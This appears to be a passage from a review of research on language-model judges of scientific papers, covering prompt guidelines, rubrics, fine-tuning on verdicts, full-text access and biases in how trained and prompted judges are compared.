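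The form of the answer matters more for some newer models. GPT-6 Astra separated accepted papers from rejected ones much better when it answered with percentiles than with ratings. Rescaling the ratings can't produce such a gain, so the model must have had information about the order of the papers that was missing from its ratings.

### Telling a judge what reviewers look for

Prompted models seem to value different things from reviewers. If ICLR 2024 had accepted papers by GPT-4o mini's ranking, it would have taken 12% of those on learning theory instead of 50%, and 56% of those on robotics instead of 32%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model's training text is biased towards practical work, or that the model can't follow difficult mathematics. If the second explanation is right, the difference reflects a lack of skill rather than different values. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez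 found that model reviews emphasise missing baselines, which is similarly indirect evidence that models value different things.

If the target is the problem, telling models the reviewers' criteria should help. Li, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review*, tested this on 1,500 ICLR 2024 papers. They gave three open-weight models the official guidelines of ICLR, NeurIPS or ACL Rolling Review (ARR), which handles reviewing for language-technology conferences. They measured root mean squared error, which gives large misses more weight than a plain average does.

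| Model | No guidelines | NeurIPS | ICLR | ARR | NeurIPS, rewritten as instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.06 | 2.07 | 2.91 | 3.18 | 3.08 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 3.86 | 2.72 | 2.91 | 3.27 | 3.18 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.58 | 2.51 | 2.89 | 3.32 | 3.32 |

Official guidelines reduced the error in eight of nine cases. Li and colleagues conclude that criteria refined by conferences are effective guidance for models too. The papers and ratings came from ICLR, yet the NeurIPS guidelines worked better than ICLR's own with every model. When ChatGPT rewrote the NeurIPS criteria as instructions, some or all of the gain disappeared. Both results are hard to explain if the models mainly needed to learn what ICLR reviewers look for.

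A simpler explanation is that the NeurIPS text makes models stricter. Li and colleagues print two of Qwen3-30B-A3B's reviews of one paper. The review under the NeurIPS guidelines lists error bars, code and a limitations section as missing and gives a 6, while the review under a different set of guidelines gives an 8. Lower scores would reduce the error even if the order of the papers stayed the same, and Li and colleagues don't report a rank correlation, which would show whether the order improved. It may have, because their scatter plots for this model show scores closer to the human ones under the NeurIPS guidelines. All the errors are still large. If the reviewers' averages had a standard deviation of about 1.2, as the ratings in the OpenReviewer test did, a judge that gave every paper the mean score would have an error of only about 1.2.

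The prompts with guidelines also explained the scale, for instance that 6 means a weak accept, which the prompt without them didn't. This can't account for Qwen3-30B-A3B's large gain with the NeurIPS text, because the ARR prompt had the same labels and made that model slightly worse.

Li and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract guidelines from human reviews. These guidelines should describe most directly what reviewers look for, but only DeepSeek-R1-32B clearly improved with them. Guidelines from reviews that the researchers had classed as bad worked about as well as those from good reviews.

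Turning the extracted guidelines into a rubric made the error about a point larger in every case. The rubric has ten questions about strengths, worth one point each, and ten about faults, which each cost a point. With a total of $t$, the paper's rating is

$$1 + 9 \times \frac{t + 10}{20},$$

rounded to a whole number. A paper with nine strengths and one fault has a total of 8 and gets a 9, even if the fault is that the main proof is wrong. A human reviewer can reject a paper for one decisive reason, but this rubric can't.

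Rubrics can also lower a judge's accuracy on questions that have correct answers, where reviewers' taste plays no part. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites an experiment in which naively generated rubrics cut GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, a benchmark of such questions, from 55.6% to 42.9%. Clearer rubrics don't necessarily bring a model closer to people, either. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), they made language-model judges agree more with each other, but not with humans.

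### Learning the target from verdicts

Examples in a prompt may convey a standard that is hard to put into words. *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (2025) points out that they are hard to use for paper reviewing, because a model usually gives its score as part of a long report and there is no single correct report to use as an example. *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025) tested prompted models on a different task, judging the quality of AI-written feedback for students. Adding example verdicts barely changed the models' average agreement with people, with kappa going from 0.604 to 0.603.

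Training a frontier model on verdicts can have a much larger effect. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models two research ideas with the same goal and asked which had done better in experiments. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs raised its accuracy from 51.9% to 77.0% on 1,585 other pairs, each with at least one idea published after the model's training data ended.

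Wen and colleagues counted answers that changed with presentation order as wrong, so random guessing would score about 25%. Their description of the untrained models as no better than random guessing doesn't account for this. If GPT-4.1's failures had all been inconsistent answers, it would have been right in 76% of single presentations. Some of the 25-point gain from training may therefore come from consistency rather than better predictions. Training on verdicts alone produced the whole gain. When they instead trained the model on its own reasoning from cases where it had been right, it scored about 48%.

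This experiment shows that a strong general model can lack a skill that training on a few thousand labels teaches. Its labels record what worked rather than what reviewers liked, so it doesn't show that reviewers' taste is such a skill. A direct test would fine-tune a frontier model on reviewers' ratings and compare its rank correlation with reviewers before and after. Shin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on written reviews, and its criticisms then matched reviewers' less well.

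A more precise target may be easier to learn. *PaperCritic* (Ryu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model only to find threats to a paper's soundness. GPT-5.4 first labelled 23,215 criticisms of 989 ICLR papers, some written by people and some by GPT-5.2. Only 27% passed, meaning that their premises were correct and they cast real doubt on a main claim or the central evidence for it. Training then rewarded the model for reviews in which most points passed and which covered the known valid criticisms.

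PaperCritic outperformed frontier models on 100 held-out papers, but GPT-5.4 also graded this test, so the trained model had learned the grader's standard. GPT-5.4's labels correlated with three experts' labels at 0.624, about as well as the experts' labels correlated with each other (0.597), so that standard isn't arbitrary. Training also improved the model's reviews of code, legal contracts, stories and papers from Nature journals. The model must therefore have learned more than ICLR's conventions, though GPT-5.4 graded these tests too.

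### Abstracts, full papers and literature searches

Trained judges often read less of each paper than the models they beat. Zheng and colleagues' judge reached a rank correlation of 0.41 from titles and abstracts, while GLM-4.5-Air reached 0.30 with full papers. The judges that Hoepner and colleagues trained also read only abstracts. Their leads therefore can't come from seeing more of the paper. Training may give them information about the research community, such as which topics are in favour, but that is hard to distinguish from learning the target they were trained on.

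More text seems to help some prompted models. GLM's correlation fell from 0.30 to 0.21 when it compared papers from titles and abstracts alone, but Gemini's hardly changed. In *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026), a prompted judge compared 100 papers, and its agreement with people was 0.04 to 0.10 higher with the full text.

Studies of separate scores for journal articles are less encouraging. For 58 articles in information science, *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) reports that full text tended to raise ChatGPT's scores without raising their correlation with human scores. When given only abstracts, ChatGPT sometimes criticised limitations that the full paper had dealt with. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) finds that scores in health and life sciences were generally higher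 with full text, and that the kinds of article that scored well changed. A model may also make little use of the extra pages. In one example in *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?* (2025), the model responded to a full paper in essentially the same way as to its title and abstract.

A paper's own text can't establish that its idea is new. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) notes that a judge can recognise a claim of originality in an abstract without being able to verify it. A judge may even favour authors who leave out similar earlier work. Searching the literature should help, but a judge with access to earlier papers still had the problem in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a small study of 26 research ideas.

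The benefit of a search depends on what it returns. On 600 of Wen and colleagues' pairs, GPT-4.1 scored 42.0% without a search, 38.8% with the abstracts of related papers and 53.0% with summaries of the whole papers. With abstracts alone, it tended to favour older ideas. The summaries added 11 points, and fine-tuning added about 25 more. Missing information therefore weakens prompted judges, but in this experiment lack of training weakened them more.

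### Comparisons that favour the trained judge

Counting ties as errors created most of the apparent lead over o4-mini in Bao and colleagues' test. Counting answers that change with the order of the options as errors has a similar effect, because those answers still contain information. Wang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on RewardBench with three possible answers (first, second or equal). It scored 56.7% when they took one answer from each order and then combined the two, and 73.1% when they combined the probabilities from both orders before choosing an answer. Marking every inconsistent pair as wrong measures consistency fairly, but it understates what a careful user could get from the model.

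Position bias may also explain some of the gain from training, from 0.08 to 0.41, in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B strongly favoured papers because of their position in the pair, and training removed this bias. Presenting every pair in both orders might have achieved part of the gain without any training.

Many of the models that trained judges are compared with are also weak or old. Zheng and colleagues used inexpensive general models. Rasool and colleagues tested ReviewGuard in 2026 against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, without giving it examples or asking it to reason step by step. They acknowledge that better prompts might shrink ReviewGuard's advantage. Weak prompting therefore favors ReviewGuard, though they say it could make their comparison conservative.

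Trained judges are often tested on papers from the same conferences as their training papers. Zheng and colleagues also tested their judge on 500 papers each from two other conferences, ICML and NeurIPS 2025. Their test statistics imply an AUROC of about 0.68 at ICML and 0.66 at NeurIPS, compared with 0.74 at ICLR. They also imply that only 28 of the ICML papers and 20 of the NeurIPS papers had been rejected, so the margins of error exceed 0.1 and the drop could be chance. At least some of the judge's skill seems to carry over to other conferences. The prompted models were not tested on these papers, so the results don't show whether the trained judge's lead over them carries over too.

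The effects of ties and offsets are well established because researchers can change the scoring without changing the model. It is still unclear how much of the trained judges' remaining lead comes from familiarity with one conference. Measuring this would require testing trained and prompted judges on the same papers, from a conference neither has seen.

### Stronger general models narrow the lead, but training helps them too

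*PRAIB* (2026) compared five model reviewers, including the trained OpenReviewer, and found that GPT-5 agreed most closely with human panels. Its agreement scores were 0.36 for ICLR and 0.26 for NeurIPS, slightly above the 0.34 and 0.24 for humans alone. GPT-5.4 matched Scientific Judge on citations, and the best frontier model came close to PaperScorer on ICLR decisions. These results suggest that general models are catching up with small trained ones, but they come from different tests. Comparing one trained judge with successive general models on the same papers would be a cleaner measurement.

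A newer model doesn't necessarily use the rating scale better. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) compares GPT-4o's scores for 276 finance papers with those of GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting. GPT-4o averaged 81.92 and GPT-5 averaged 81.93, although GPT-5 scored 58% of the papers higher than GPT-4o did and 41% lower. Anyone who needs realistic ratings would have to correct both models' scores.

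Stronger models may also gain more from training. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the same 6,000 pairs as GPT-4.1, and it improved only from 45.0% to 53.7%. They suspect that GPT-4.1 gained more because it reasons better and knows more recent research. Most trained judges of papers start from models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, so their narrow leads over frontier models don't show how much training would improve a frontier model.
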